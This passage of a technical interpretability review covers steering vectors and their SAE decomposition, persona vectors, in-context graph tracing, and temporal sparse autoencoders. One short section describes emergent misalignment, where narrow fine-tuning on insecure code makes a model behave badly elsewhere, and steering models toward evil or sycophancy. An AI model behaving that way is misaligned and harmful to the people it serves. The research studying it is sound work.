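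More examples in the prompt generally produced better vectors. The exceptions were two tasks that required counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words. The models learned both tasks from 32 examples, but the transplanted vectors recovered less than half of the resulting accuracy. When an answer had several parts, each requiring a different task, the vector mostly supported only the first part. The rest of the information may be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case moving one activation at one layer can't capture it. A model may therefore represent a task even when the transplant fails.

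### Are these vectors sums of SAE latents?

If a steering vector activates stored features, an SAE might identify them, and this worked well in one early case. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda studied an existing vector for GPT-2 XL, made by subtracting the activations on "Calm" from those on "Anger". The SAE latent most active on "Anger" clearly represented anger. Adding only that latent's direction produced more angry text than the original vector did, at the same level of damage to the model's predictions.

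Usually, however, passing a steering vector through an SAE gives a misleading list of latents. Mayne and colleagues found two reasons, using a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B. One is that the vector is much shorter than the activations the SAE was trained on, so the biases in the SAE's encoder largely determine the result. The two most active latents for the steering vector had values of 95.0 and 36.3. The same two were also the most active for a vector of zeros, at 89.1 and 35.9.

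Scaling the vector up to a normal length doesn't solve this. Activations contain a large component that is present for any text, and the SAE's biases compensate for it. For example, ordinary activations have a strongly negative projection onto the direction of the most active latent, which a bias of about 86 brings close to zero. Subtracting two activations removes the common component, but the encoder still adds the bias.

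The other problem is that an SAE can't give a latent a negative activity, while a difference between prompts naturally has negative parts, such as the −3 in the Monday vector (2, −3). The earlier SAE had the directions (1, 0) for Monday, (0, 1) for medical appointment and (−0.6, −0.8) for program code. Suppose its TopK encoder keeps the two largest activities and has no bias, so the first problem doesn't arise.

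| Latent | Difference between the prompts | SAE's activity for (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 2 |
| Medical appointment | −3 | 0 |
| Program code | 0 | 1.2 |

The SAE drops the medical component and represents the vector with the program code direction, though none of the prompts mentioned code. It uses this direction because it points largely away from the medical one, with a cosine similarity of −0.8. The reconstruction is (1.28, −0.96), which misses 36% of the vector's squared length.

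Mayne and colleagues found a real pair of latents with almost the same relation, a cosine similarity of −0.82. When they applied the SAE to the steering vector, the latent that was strongly active on the negative prompts had an activity of zero, while the other, which was rarely active on either set of prompts, was active. Of all the latents active on at least one set, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, so an SAE applied to the steering vector may miss about half of what changed between the two sets.

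The wedding vector that Conmy and Nanda studied shows that the negative parts can matter for steering. The positive prompt was "I talk about weddings constantly", and the negative prompt added "do not". Latents picked by hand from the positive prompt made a poor steering vector. Adding three to five of the latents most active on the negative prompt improved it considerably, though the researchers couldn't explain why. The vector also contained features for spaces, because the shorter prompt was padded with them. Removing those features improved the steering and eliminated double spaces in the output, which is good evidence that they were a confound.

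Mayne and colleagues propose encoding each prompt's activation before subtracting. This gives the SAE normal inputs and allows negative differences. In the Monday example, it produces the middle column of the table. But even a correct list may not fully explain what the vector does, because its effect can depend on the activation it is added to. Adding (2, −3) to (1, 4) gives (3, 1), which has less medical content than (1, 4). Adding it to an activation with no medical content pushes towards code instead.

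Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used a method of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B. They encoded every activation, kept the latents whose average activity differed most between the positive and negative prompts, and computed the difference of means from the filtered reconstructions. With the best number of latents for each concept, steering improved for five of six concepts. The success rate rose from 16% to 26% for sycophancy but fell from 34% to 32% for refusal. The gains are modest, each test had only 50 prompts, and the researchers report the best of four settings.

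Task-vector cleaning takes another route. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, start with the SAE's list of activities θ for a task vector, rebuild the vector from it, and add the result to prompts without examples. They then adjust θ to minimise

loss = −log P(correct answers) + λ‖θ‖₁

The first term preserves the vector's effect on the task, and the second removes latents that don't contribute to it. This algorithm, mentioned earlier, cut the number of active latents by 50 to 80%. It can correct the encoder's mistakes because it uses the encoder only as a starting point. However, it selects latents that produce the right answer, and these may not be the ones the prompt's examples activated.

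Kharlapenko and colleagues have evidence that the examples do activate many of the remaining latents. The task-execution features had 90% of their activity on the arrow tokens, just before an answer, where transferable task vectors also form. In ordinary text, the antonym feature was active on "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" appeared. The researchers also found task-detection features, which had 97% of their activity on the answers in the examples. Removing these from the activations made the corresponding execution features much less active. For these familiar tasks, then, the vector consists largely of stored features.

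### Persona vectors and fine-tuning

The best evidence that training stored some elicited directions comes from personality traits. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy. The model answers the same questions under instructions that encourage a trait and under instructions that suppress it. According to *Persona Matters* (2026), a second model scores the answers from 0 to 100, and the method uses only those that score at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the tokens of the two sets of answers.

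*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. For instance, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Adding the relevant persona vector caused such behaviour, and subtracting the vector suppressed it.

The researchers found the vectors using only prompts, before the change in weights that the vectors were used to predict. The likely explanation is that the original model already had a direction for the trait, and that both the prompts and the fine-tuning moved activations along it. If fine-tuning built a new direction for each new behaviour, there would be little reason for that direction to match the one found with prompts. *Where is the Mind?* suggests that fine-tuning shifts an existing trait because this lowers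 the loss more easily than learning a narrow habit.

On a weaker reading, a vector averaged over evil answers might mainly represent that the text so far is evil, and would then respond to any model that writes such text. The steering results suggest that this is not the complete explanation. A direction that represents evil text across prompts and versions of the model would still be a stored feature, although "persona" might be the wrong name for it.

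Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested directly whether the weights store such directions. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, each with different weights. Early checkpoints can't follow instructions, so the prompts described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do in some situation. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, the main stage of training on general text. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, so chat training can't have created the directions that the early checkpoints and the chat model share.

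Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector from descriptions, and also from dialogues and from stories about Alex. They added each vector to the model in all three kinds of text. The average score for evil, which was 1.6 out of 100 at baseline, rose by 12.8 points with the vector from descriptions, 9.9 with the one from dialogues and 12.2 with the one from stories. The vector is therefore unlikely to reflect only one way of prompting.

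But the direction changed considerably after it first appeared. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That is much more than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lay along the final direction. The traits also developed at different rates. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining.

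The main results held in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on its chat version. A model can therefore store an elicited direction at one point in training, and that direction can still work poorly on a later version of the model.

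## Can a prompt build structure that training did not store?

Persona vectors and most task vectors seem to draw on features already in the weights, because the prompts concerned traits and relations covered in training. The scrambled week is different because only the prompt supplies its order. The example comes from a larger experiment by Park and colleagues, who call the task in-context graph tracing.

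### Tracing a random grid

Park and colleagues place 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They take a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a neighbouring word above, below, left or right, and list the words in the order visited. The prompt is only this list, without instructions or any mention of the grid. They measure the model's accuracy at each word as the total probability it gives to that word's neighbours.

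To look for the grid inside the model, they average each word's activations at one layer over the last 50 tokens. They plot the 16 resulting vectors along their first two principal components. With a long enough walk, the plot for layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B shows a slightly uneven grid, with each word close to its neighbours. In another version, the words are arranged in a ring and the prompt lists random pairs of neighbours. "Apple" and "orange" are close together at layer 6, where their ordinary meanings still have a strong influence. By layer 26 they are on opposite sides of the ring, matching their places in the random arrangement.

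A plot can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured the *Dirichlet energy*, which is the sum of the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², over all pairs of neighbours i and j

Here h_i is the average activation for word i. The energy is low when neighbours in the graph have similar activations. Suppose the graph is just three words in a row, "apple", "car" and "bird", and each activation is a single number.

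| Arrangement | apple | car | bird | Energy | Energy as a share of all squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the order of the graph | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| In a different order | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| In the order of the graph, at half the size | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 |
| All at one point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The last two rows show that the raw energy also falls when the activations shrink or merge, even if they don't follow the graph any better. Dividing the energy by the total squared distance between all pairs, neighbours or not, removes this effect. The resulting share is 0.67 for three points at equal distances from each other, so a value well below that indicates that the activations follow the graph.

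In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy fell as the walk grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model infers the structure before using it to predict. They also proved that if activations minimise the energy without collapsing, their leading principal components reproduce a standard way of drawing the graph. The measured components matched that drawing closely for the grid and the ring (cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95) and less closely for a hexagonal lattice (about 0.75).

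In a further test, Park and colleagues replaced the first two components of the activation for the walk's last word with those of another word, and checked whether the model's top prediction became a neighbour of that other word. On the grid this happened in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Replacing three components raised it to 68%. The components therefore have some effect on the prediction, but don't account for all of it.

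### A by-product of copying?

Arditi (2026) proposes a simpler account in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. The model could solve the task with induction heads, which copy whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current word. These rely on previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding token to each token's activation. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so the copied word is a valid answer and the model needs no map of the grid.

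To test this, Arditi disabled attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B by setting their output to zero. Accuracy after a long walk fell from about 0.90 to about 0.40 without the 32 strongest induction heads, to about 0.30 without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, and only to about 0.85 without 32 random heads. Disabling the previous-token heads also made the grid disappear from the plot, but the grid remained without the induction heads. A model can therefore have the grid in its activations and still do badly at the task.

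Previous-token heads could also produce the grid by themselves. In a random walk, the predecessor of every word is one of its neighbours, so the average activation for a word contains some of each neighbour. The three-word example shows how much this can do. Let a, c and b be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for "apple", "car" and "bird". All three pairs are equally far apart, so the energy share is 0.67. Now add to each word the average of its neighbours:

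apple: a + c

car: c + (a + b)/2

bird: b + c

The vector for "car" is now exactly halfway between the other two. The three words lie on a straight line in the same order as in the graph, and the energy share is 0.33. Arditi applied the same step to 16 random vectors with 4,096 entries each, and a clear grid appeared in the plot. In the real model, the activation for "math" after "plane" also tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

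This account is consistent with the earlier test of moving a word on the grid. Changing a word's leading components also changes which word the activation resembles, and induction heads might then copy that other word's successors. Under this account, though, the grid should appear earlier than it does, because previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk. The toy calculation also adds the neighbour's vector unchanged, whereas a real attention head transforms it first.

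Two other groups argue that the model does more than copy. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-27B long walks on a 6-by-6 grid of words, followed by short test walks. A test walk counted as new if no run of four words in it had occurred before. The model favoured valid neighbours almost as strongly on new walks as on walks repeated from the prompt. But the grid has only 60 pairs of neighbours, and a walk of about 1,000 steps crosses each pair about 17 times on average, so copying single steps would work equally well on both kinds of walk.

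Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring and found both arrangements in perpendicular subspaces of Llama-3.1-8B's activations. They argue that copying would have blended the two, and conclude that copying and a representation of the graph operate together. But principal components are always perpendicular, so the perpendicularity is weak evidence. Their normalised energy for the ring also rose slightly as the context grew, from 0.785 to 0.828, when it should have fallen.

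Their stronger evidence comes from taking the activation of the last token in a grid context and inserting it into a ring context that ended with the same word. At layer 30, this moved the predictions 99% of the way to those for the grid. It even raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never been adjacent in the ring context. The activation therefore determines the answer by that layer. But the grid context almost certainly contained those pairs, and copying could have put them into the activation before the transplant.

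### Two results for the redefined week

Weekdays, unlike random words, have a stored order that can compete with a new one. When Park and colleagues scrambled the week, the calendar circle remained in the first two principal components at layer 21, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The energy for the new ring decreased in those later components. The predictions changed more completely, following the calendar at first and then the new order as examples accumulated. So the stored order still accounted for most of the variation among the activations while the output followed the prompt.

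David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, found the reverse inside the model. They tell the model that the calendar has changed, list the days in the only valid order, and ask a question such as which day comes two steps after Monday, without giving examples. They record the activation at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers, and average it over 36 questions about each day. They calculate the rank correlation between the distances among the seven averages and the distances between the days on a ring. A score of 1 means that days further apart on the ring are always further apart in the activations.

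| Model | Declared order: days | Declared order: months | Calendar order: days | Calendar order: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | +0.81 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | +0.54 | −0.03 | +0.14 |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.58 | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | +0.59 | −0.06 | +0.23 |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | +0.71 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.44 | +0.19 |
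| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.46 | +0.24 | +0.38 |

With the ordinary calendar in the prompt, the same measurement in Gemma-31B gave +0.87 for the calendar and −0.10 for the scrambled order, so the geometry changes with the prompt. The questions also contribute, since the declared order's lead over the calendar fell from 0.90 to about 0.5 when the prompt only mentioned a day or included it in a short story.

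Larger models did better within each family, but size wasn't the only factor. Even the smallest Gemma model followed the declared order of days, while Qwen-9B kept the calendar order for days but followed the declared order for months. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.08 for the declared order, which suggests that it built no map.

Differences in the prompts and models could reconcile the two studies. Park and colleagues left the model to infer the order from pairs of neighbours, while David and Fomin stated the order and said that the normal one didn't apply. Park and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model in the later study, for their main results.

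The third difference is which token the activations came from. Park and colleagues averaged activations on the day names, while David and Fomin used the end of the prompt. David and Fomin also measured the score at successive tokens of the question in Gemma-31B. At the day's name, the activations still had the calendar order, but by the end of the sentence they had the declared one. The choice of token was enough to reverse the result within a single model and prompt, so it probably explains much of the disagreement. The activations at "Monday" can keep the day's stored place in the week while those at a later token represent the place the prompt assigns it.

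The prompts in the graph task end with a day name, so a single activation there has to represent the current day and prepare the next one. That may be why Park and colleagues found both rings at once. Their measure also favours the stored ring, because the leading components show what varies most, whether or not it affects the answer.

### A week in the shape of a tree

When a prompt gives the days a new circular order, the model might only be moving them around on a stored circle. David and Fomin therefore also declared a hierarchy, which no reordering of a circle could produce, with one day at the top, two below it, and four below those. In Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B, the circle disappeared and the distances between the days matched their levels in the hierarchy, with scores of +0.67 and +0.68.

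However, the result only loosely resembles a tree. When the researchers used unrelated nouns instead of days, words at the same level grouped together, and a parent and its child were the furthest apart. The activations therefore mainly represent a word's level and only weakly represent its branch. The level might reflect the word's role in the prompt, since the top word appears only as a parent, the bottom words only as children, and those in between as both. The grouping by level remained when the researchers shuffled the list so that siblings weren't next to each other, but shuffling doesn't change these roles.

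They then tested whether the declared order affects the answer. In a question about one day, they replaced the activation at that day's name with the activation for another day from the same prompt. If the question is about Monday and the replacement comes from Friday, a model that uses the activation should name the day after Friday. Gemma-31B always did, giving Friday's successor in the declared order when the prompt had declared one and Saturday when the prompt used the ordinary calendar. The researchers tried all 42 ordered pairs of days with two scrambled orders. Replacing the activation with a random vector of the same length produced the expected answer 14% of the time, which is chance.

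The same intervention therefore has different results under different prompts, which a table of successors stored in the weights can't explain. But the prompt lists the days in the new order, so a model could find the inserted day in that list and read off the next entry without using any ring. David and Fomin acknowledge that their test shows where the day's identity is used, but not which geometric direction carries it.

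Their behavioural results also suggest that the ring is of limited use. Gemma-31B was always right about the next day in the declared order, but its accuracy averaged only 57% over questions of one to six steps. In the calendar order, its accuracy stayed close to perfect for every number of steps. When it wrote out each step, it was always right in the declared order too. The model seems able to move through the declared order one step at a time and through the stored order several steps at once.

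### Decodable or usable

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use the structure that appears in their activations during the graph task. They call a representation inert in a given context if it can be decoded but has no causal effect on the response. Using three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, they first confirmed that the activations came to mirror the graph.

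One experiment placed the walk either in the model's own partly written reply, which the model only had to continue, or in the user's message, with an instruction to give the next word. The models usually chose a valid neighbour in the first case but had difficulty in the second. The activations reflected the graph's structure about equally well in both cases, and a longer walk didn't help.

Copying would explain the difference, because an induction head matches the current token against earlier ones. The current token is the last word of the walk when the model continues the walk, but when it answers a user, formatting tokens come in between, so the head has no word from the walk to match. A model that could use a map of the grid should have had less trouble answering.

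The second experiment tests more than next-step prediction. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the one two places below it on the grid, and then a new word to match. These pairs never occur next to each other in the walk, so the model can't get the answer by copying, but it could work it out if it had a usable grid.

On the 4-by-4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time for both one-step and two-step rules, only slightly better than the 33% that simple guessing strategies would give. For the one-step rule, a model could pick any neighbour at random. For the two-step rule, the grid has only eight valid pairs, and the prompt uses six as examples. That leaves three words that are in neither the examples nor the question, and a model could pick one of them at random.

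When Lepori and colleagues described the grid in the prompt by giving each word's coordinates, some models scored over 75%, so they were able to learn the rule. The difficulty was therefore mainly in using what they had inferred from the walk. The grid also became less distinct in the activations of the same words once the examples began. Neighbour mixing would have that effect, because the token before a word in the examples is no longer its neighbour on the grid.

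Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better on lines of words but also did badly on grids. Lepori and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, so current models may do better. When the prompt included the coordinates, the two Gemini models were almost always right.

### Evidence that models use what forms in context

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models had to name the object that a description refers to, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The prompt began with up to 48 examples. Llama 3.1 70B was right 75% of the time with one example and 88% of the time with 24.

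Xu and colleagues looked for a subspace, a limited set of directions, in which the objects kept the same arrangement from the middle layers to the late ones. They replaced the descriptions in the examples with wrong ones, which made the correct answer less likely, and then restored only the part of the activation in this subspace. At about layer 40 of 80, this recovered 91% of the lost log-probability of the correct answer. Restoring a random subspace of the same size recovered far less. Removing the subspace made the answers worse but didn't eliminate the ability, so the model has other ways to reach the answer.

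They also took the difference between two objects under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace from another set, and added it there. The prediction moved towards the intended object. This is better evidence that the model uses the structure than the weekday swap test, because the intervention depends on how the objects are arranged relative to each other.

The results don't contradict those of Lepori and colleagues, because the prompts supplied different things. The model had learned in training what a moon is and how it relates to other objects, and the examples mainly specified what to do with a description. As the number of examples grew, the arrangements from different sets of examples also became more alike, as one would expect if the prompt activated stored structure. A random grid has no stored structure to activate, so its arrangement has to change with every prompt.

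Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, study structure that comes closer to being supplied only by the prompt. Their task uses four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". For each word, the model chooses left or right and is told whether it was correct. Then all the correct choices reverse without warning. A model that learns each word separately has to make four mistakes, while one that infers a hidden rule change can correct all its choices after one mistake.

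Models did this in only some sessions, and larger models did it more often. When they succeeded, the higher layers represented the current rule along a direction that was similar across different choices and outcomes. Zeng and Wang then trained models to have this geometry in the higher layers, and the share of sessions with successful inference rose 2.7-fold. The geometry seems to help the model use a rule that exists only in the prompt. However, the training changed the weights, so it may have changed other things too, and the result doesn't show that the original models relied on the geometry.

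### New geometry or old parts rearranged

The prompt determines which words are neighbours, since both the grid and the order of the week were random. David and Fomin leave open how much of the geometry the model builds. They reason that the model must construct an order for unrelated nouns from the prompt, because it has no stored order to retrieve. For weekdays, their measurements can't distinguish a new ring from a stored one that the model has rearranged.

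Even the results with nouns don't fully settle whether a prompt can build new structure. Training may have stored a general template for cycles, and the model might assign each noun to a place on it. In that case only the order would be new, because the ring would come from training. The rings from different prompts should then lie in the same plane of activation space, even when the prompts use unrelated words. None of these experiments establishes whether they do.

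Neighbour mixing suggests a third possibility, in which the prompt arranges existing directions in a new way. In the three-word example, the vector for "apple" became a + c, the sum of two vectors that were there from the start. The mixing needed no template of a line and added no direction outside the span of the three words' original vectors. An SAE with a fixed dictionary could in principle describe such a grid entirely with old latents. Whether this counts as building or rearranging depends on whether the question is about directions or about the relations among words.

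The procedures that turn a prompt into an arrangement are more clearly a product of training. Hosseini and colleagues found that the path of activations from token to token became straighter with more context in grid walks, but not consistently in question-and-answer tasks. They suggest that models learn a set of mechanisms in training and that the context determines which one operates. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced a circuit for applying abstract rules to arbitrary tokens. The circuit already worked well before the models became accurate, and examples in the prompt strengthened it. Individual attention heads contributed up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. Inserting activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one.

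## Can one activation be split into a contextual part and a new part?

A random grid takes hundreds of tokens to appear in a model's activations, but an ordinary SAE encodes each token's activation separately from the earlier ones. Several groups have designed methods that take token order into account. One method divides each activation into a part that carries over from the preceding text and a part that the latest token adds. A representation can carry over from earlier text even if that text did not create it, so this split does not necessarily separate what the prompt created from what training stored.

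### What an SAE's loss assumes about neighbouring tokens

For a text of T tokens, an SAE's loss is a sum with one term per token:

loss = Σ_t [ ‖x_t − D z_t‖² + λ R(z_t) ]

Here x_t is the activation at token t, z_t is the list of latent activities, D contains the latents' directions, and R is the sparsity penalty. No term in the loss involves more than one token, so shuffling the order of the activations would not change it.

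Lubana and colleagues work out what this implies by treating the loss as a negative log-probability. On this reading, the penalty expresses how probable a list of latents is before anyone has seen the activation. A sum of logarithms corresponds to a product of probabilities:

P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z_1)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

If a joint probability has one separate factor per token, the tokens are independent, so knowing which latents are active at one token gives no information about which are active at the next. The factor is also the same function at every position, so the number of active latents should have the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end. A TopK SAE is stricter, since it uses at most k latents at every token.

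In an article on cosmology, a latent for cosmology might have an activity of 1 on a hundred tokens in a row. An L1 penalty adds 100λ to the loss for this, the same as for a hundred unrelated latents that each have an activity of 1 on a single token. The penalty is no lower for the cosmology latent, even though its activity has a simpler description, which is that the whole passage is about cosmology.

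An assumption of this kind is a starting point that evidence from the activations can outweigh. Luo and colleagues found that after a latent in an ordinary SAE had been active, later activations stayed aligned with the latent's direction. This alignment was still measurable 512 tokens later in natural documents, but it disappeared much sooner in control texts spliced together from unrelated sentences.

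Ignoring this dependence makes reconstruction only slightly worse. When Luo and colleagues let the previous token's latents contribute to the current reconstruction, each along its own direction, the remaining error on Gemma-2-2B fell by only about 0.4%. The assumption is wrong, but it may mainly affect which latents the SAE finds rather than how accurately it reconstructs the activations.

### How much activations depend on earlier text

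To test the assumption of constant sparsity, Lubana and colleagues estimated how many directions the activations occupy at each position in a text. They took activations from the same position in M different texts, scaled them to length 1, and put all their dot products in a table G. The estimate is

d = (M² − M) / (‖G‖² − M)

where ‖G‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If the activations spread evenly over four perpendicular directions, d is about 4. If 70% of their squared length lies along one direction and 10% along each of three others, d is about 1.9. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, d rose steadily along the text. It stayed almost constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

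They conclude that later activations contain more concepts, so a fixed budget of latents may become too small. They also prove that an accurate SAE with too small a budget must use different sets of latents for activations that are close together. For instance, an SAE limited to one latent at a time would have to cut the weekday circle into arcs and give each arc its own latent.

The measurement supports the conclusion only indirectly, because it compares different texts. Even if every activation contained exactly one concept, d would rise as the texts covered more varied subjects.

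The test for independence measured how much of an activation could be written as a weighted sum of the preceding ones. This is the source of the earlier figure that 500 preceding tokens account for up to 80% of the variance. Some of that would be expected by chance. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random vector's squared length, which is still far below 80%.

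However, the weights in the sum were fitted to the current activation. The result therefore shows that an activation lies largely within the space that earlier activations span, but not that anyone could have predicted it before the token arrived.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose a different decomposition, called Temporal Feature Analysis:

x_t ≈ D z_p,t + D z_n,t

The code z_p represents the predictable part of the activation, and z_n represents the new part. A separate network, fitted to the frozen model's activations, computes both.

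1. It encodes the current activation and all the earlier ones with the dictionary D. An attention layer compares the current encoding with each earlier one and assigns the earlier ones weights w_ts that add up to 1. The predictable code is the weighted average z_p,t = Σ_(s<t) w_ts v_s, where v_s is a transformed version of the encoding at token s.
2. It subtracts the predictable part from the activation, which leaves x_t − D z_p,t.
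3. It encodes the remainder as an ordinary SAE would: z_n,t = TopK(Dᵀ(x_t − D z_p,t)).

Fitting minimises the error of the combined reconstruction. The sparsity constraint applies only to the new code, z_n, so the predictable code can use any number of latents. The method still assumes independence across tokens, but only for the new codes, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even this assumption may be false.

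According to Luo and colleagues, before subtracting the predictable part, the method also rescales it to fit the current activation as closely as possible. Suppose, for example, that an activation has two numbers, the first representing "Monday" and the second "medical appointment", and that the token "Monday" in a dentist's message has the activation (3, 1).

| Earlier activations that receive the weight | Weighted average | Predictable part | New part |
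|---|---|---|---|
| "dentist" (0, 5) and "appointment" (0, 3), half each | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| An earlier "Monday" (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |

In the first case, a quarter of (0, 4) is the closest match to (3, 1), and the Monday latent alone can represent the remainder. A TopK SAE limited to one latent would not have represented the appointment. In the second case, Monday has already appeared in the message, so nothing new remains.

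Here, part of an activation is "predictable" if a weighted mixture of earlier activations can reproduce it. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning because the attention layer uses the current activation to choose the weights.

### What the split recovered in Gemma-2-2B

On web text, Temporal Feature Analysis and a BatchTopK SAE each explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations. On stories, they explained 73% and 72%, respectively. A version of Temporal Feature Analysis with only the predictable part explained 40% on web text and 29% on stories, so the method needs both parts.

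In the full version, the predictable part made up 74 to 81% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11 to 17% of the variance, while the new part explained about 65%. Lubana and colleagues reason that a slow signal dominates an activation's average size, whereas variance reflects changes from token to token. A component shared by all activations would produce the same pattern, because it adds length but no variance. Mayne and colleagues found a large component of this kind in the same model, so the predictable part's length is weak evidence that most of an activation comes from the prompt.

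The next test separated slow and fast changes directly. Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform to break the sequence of activations into frequencies, then divided these into a slow half and a fast half with about equal energy. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between pairs of tokens in each code matched those in each half.

| Code | Similarity to the slow half | Similarity to the fast half |
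|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

Ordinary SAEs thus mix the contextual and new parts, with a bias towards fast changes. Grouping a story's tokens by their ordinary SAE codes mostly put identical words together, such as an "and" from one scene with an "and" from another. Grouping them by their predictable codes put tokens from the same event together. In 50 synthetic stories with clear breaks between events, the predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events.

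They also tested sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Clustering the predictable codes linked the words according to the correct reading, while SAE codes followed the misleading one. In 50 such sentences, the similarities between the predictable codes for the subject, verb and object were nearly the same as in 50 unambiguous versions. This second result is less informative, because codes that change little from word to word would produce the same result even without any analysis of the grammar.

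The graph-tracing task is the most relevant here because the model can learn the grid only from the prompt. Lubana and colleagues used a 3-by-3 grid and a walk of 500 tokens. The first principal components of the predictable codes showed the grid clearly, while those of the new codes and ordinary SAE codes showed it only in part. They then moved the last word's code to another word's position on the grid. Moving the predictable code changed the model's predictions as intended for four of the nine words. Editing the new code also worked for two of those four words, and editing the SAE codes had essentially no effect.

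The grid may look clearer for at least two reasons other than better separation of context. The predictable part is a weighted average of earlier activations. In Arditi's experiment, averaging neighbours was enough to make a grid appear among random vectors, so the analyser's own attention layer could sharpen the grid. The predictable code also has no sparsity limit, so it can preserve shapes that an SAE has to approximate with a few latents. The edits are better evidence because they changed the model's predictions, but they failed for most of the words.

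### Unstable training and late layers

Early in fitting, the new part does most of the reconstruction, because copying an activation is easier than assembling it from earlier ones. As the dictionary improves, the predictable part normally takes over. On Llama models with a TopK encoder, however, the new part often suddenly became dominant again and made the predictable part useless. Switching to BatchTopK solved this problem.

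The split was also weaker in late layers. At layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that doesn't help choose the next token. If so, ordinary SAEs may be well suited to those layers.

When Luo and colleagues trained the method themselves, it explained only 62% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 73% for a BatchTopK SAE with the same dictionary size. The method's attention layer had about 1.07 billion parameters, while the whole SAE had 75.5 million. But they used about half as many training tokens as Lubana and colleagues, which may have put the larger network at a disadvantage, since its predictable part becomes useful only later in training. Whether the method matches ordinary SAEs seems to depend on how much it is trained.

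### Neighbours, turns and rates of decay

Other designs make different assumptions about time. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, compare neighbouring tokens. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average over a whole turn of a conversation. The Persistent SAEs of Luo and colleagues carry each latent's activity forward at its own rate. (The conference version of *Priors in Time* by Lubana and colleagues also uses the name "Temporal SAE", but for Temporal Feature Analysis.)

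| Design | Assumption | What determines which latents are slow |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | High-level content is similar at neighbouring tokens | The researcher reserves 20% of the latents for it |
| Turn-averaged SAE | The important properties of a turn survive averaging | Every latent describes a whole turn |
| Persistent SAE | Each latent's state fades at a constant rate | Fitting sets a separate rate λ for each latent |

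In a Temporal SAE, the reserved latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the full dictionary adds the detail. An extra loss compares the reserved latents at one token with those at the preceding token, both in the same text and in the other texts of the batch. It includes the term

−log [ exp(s_own) / Σ_j exp(s_j) ]

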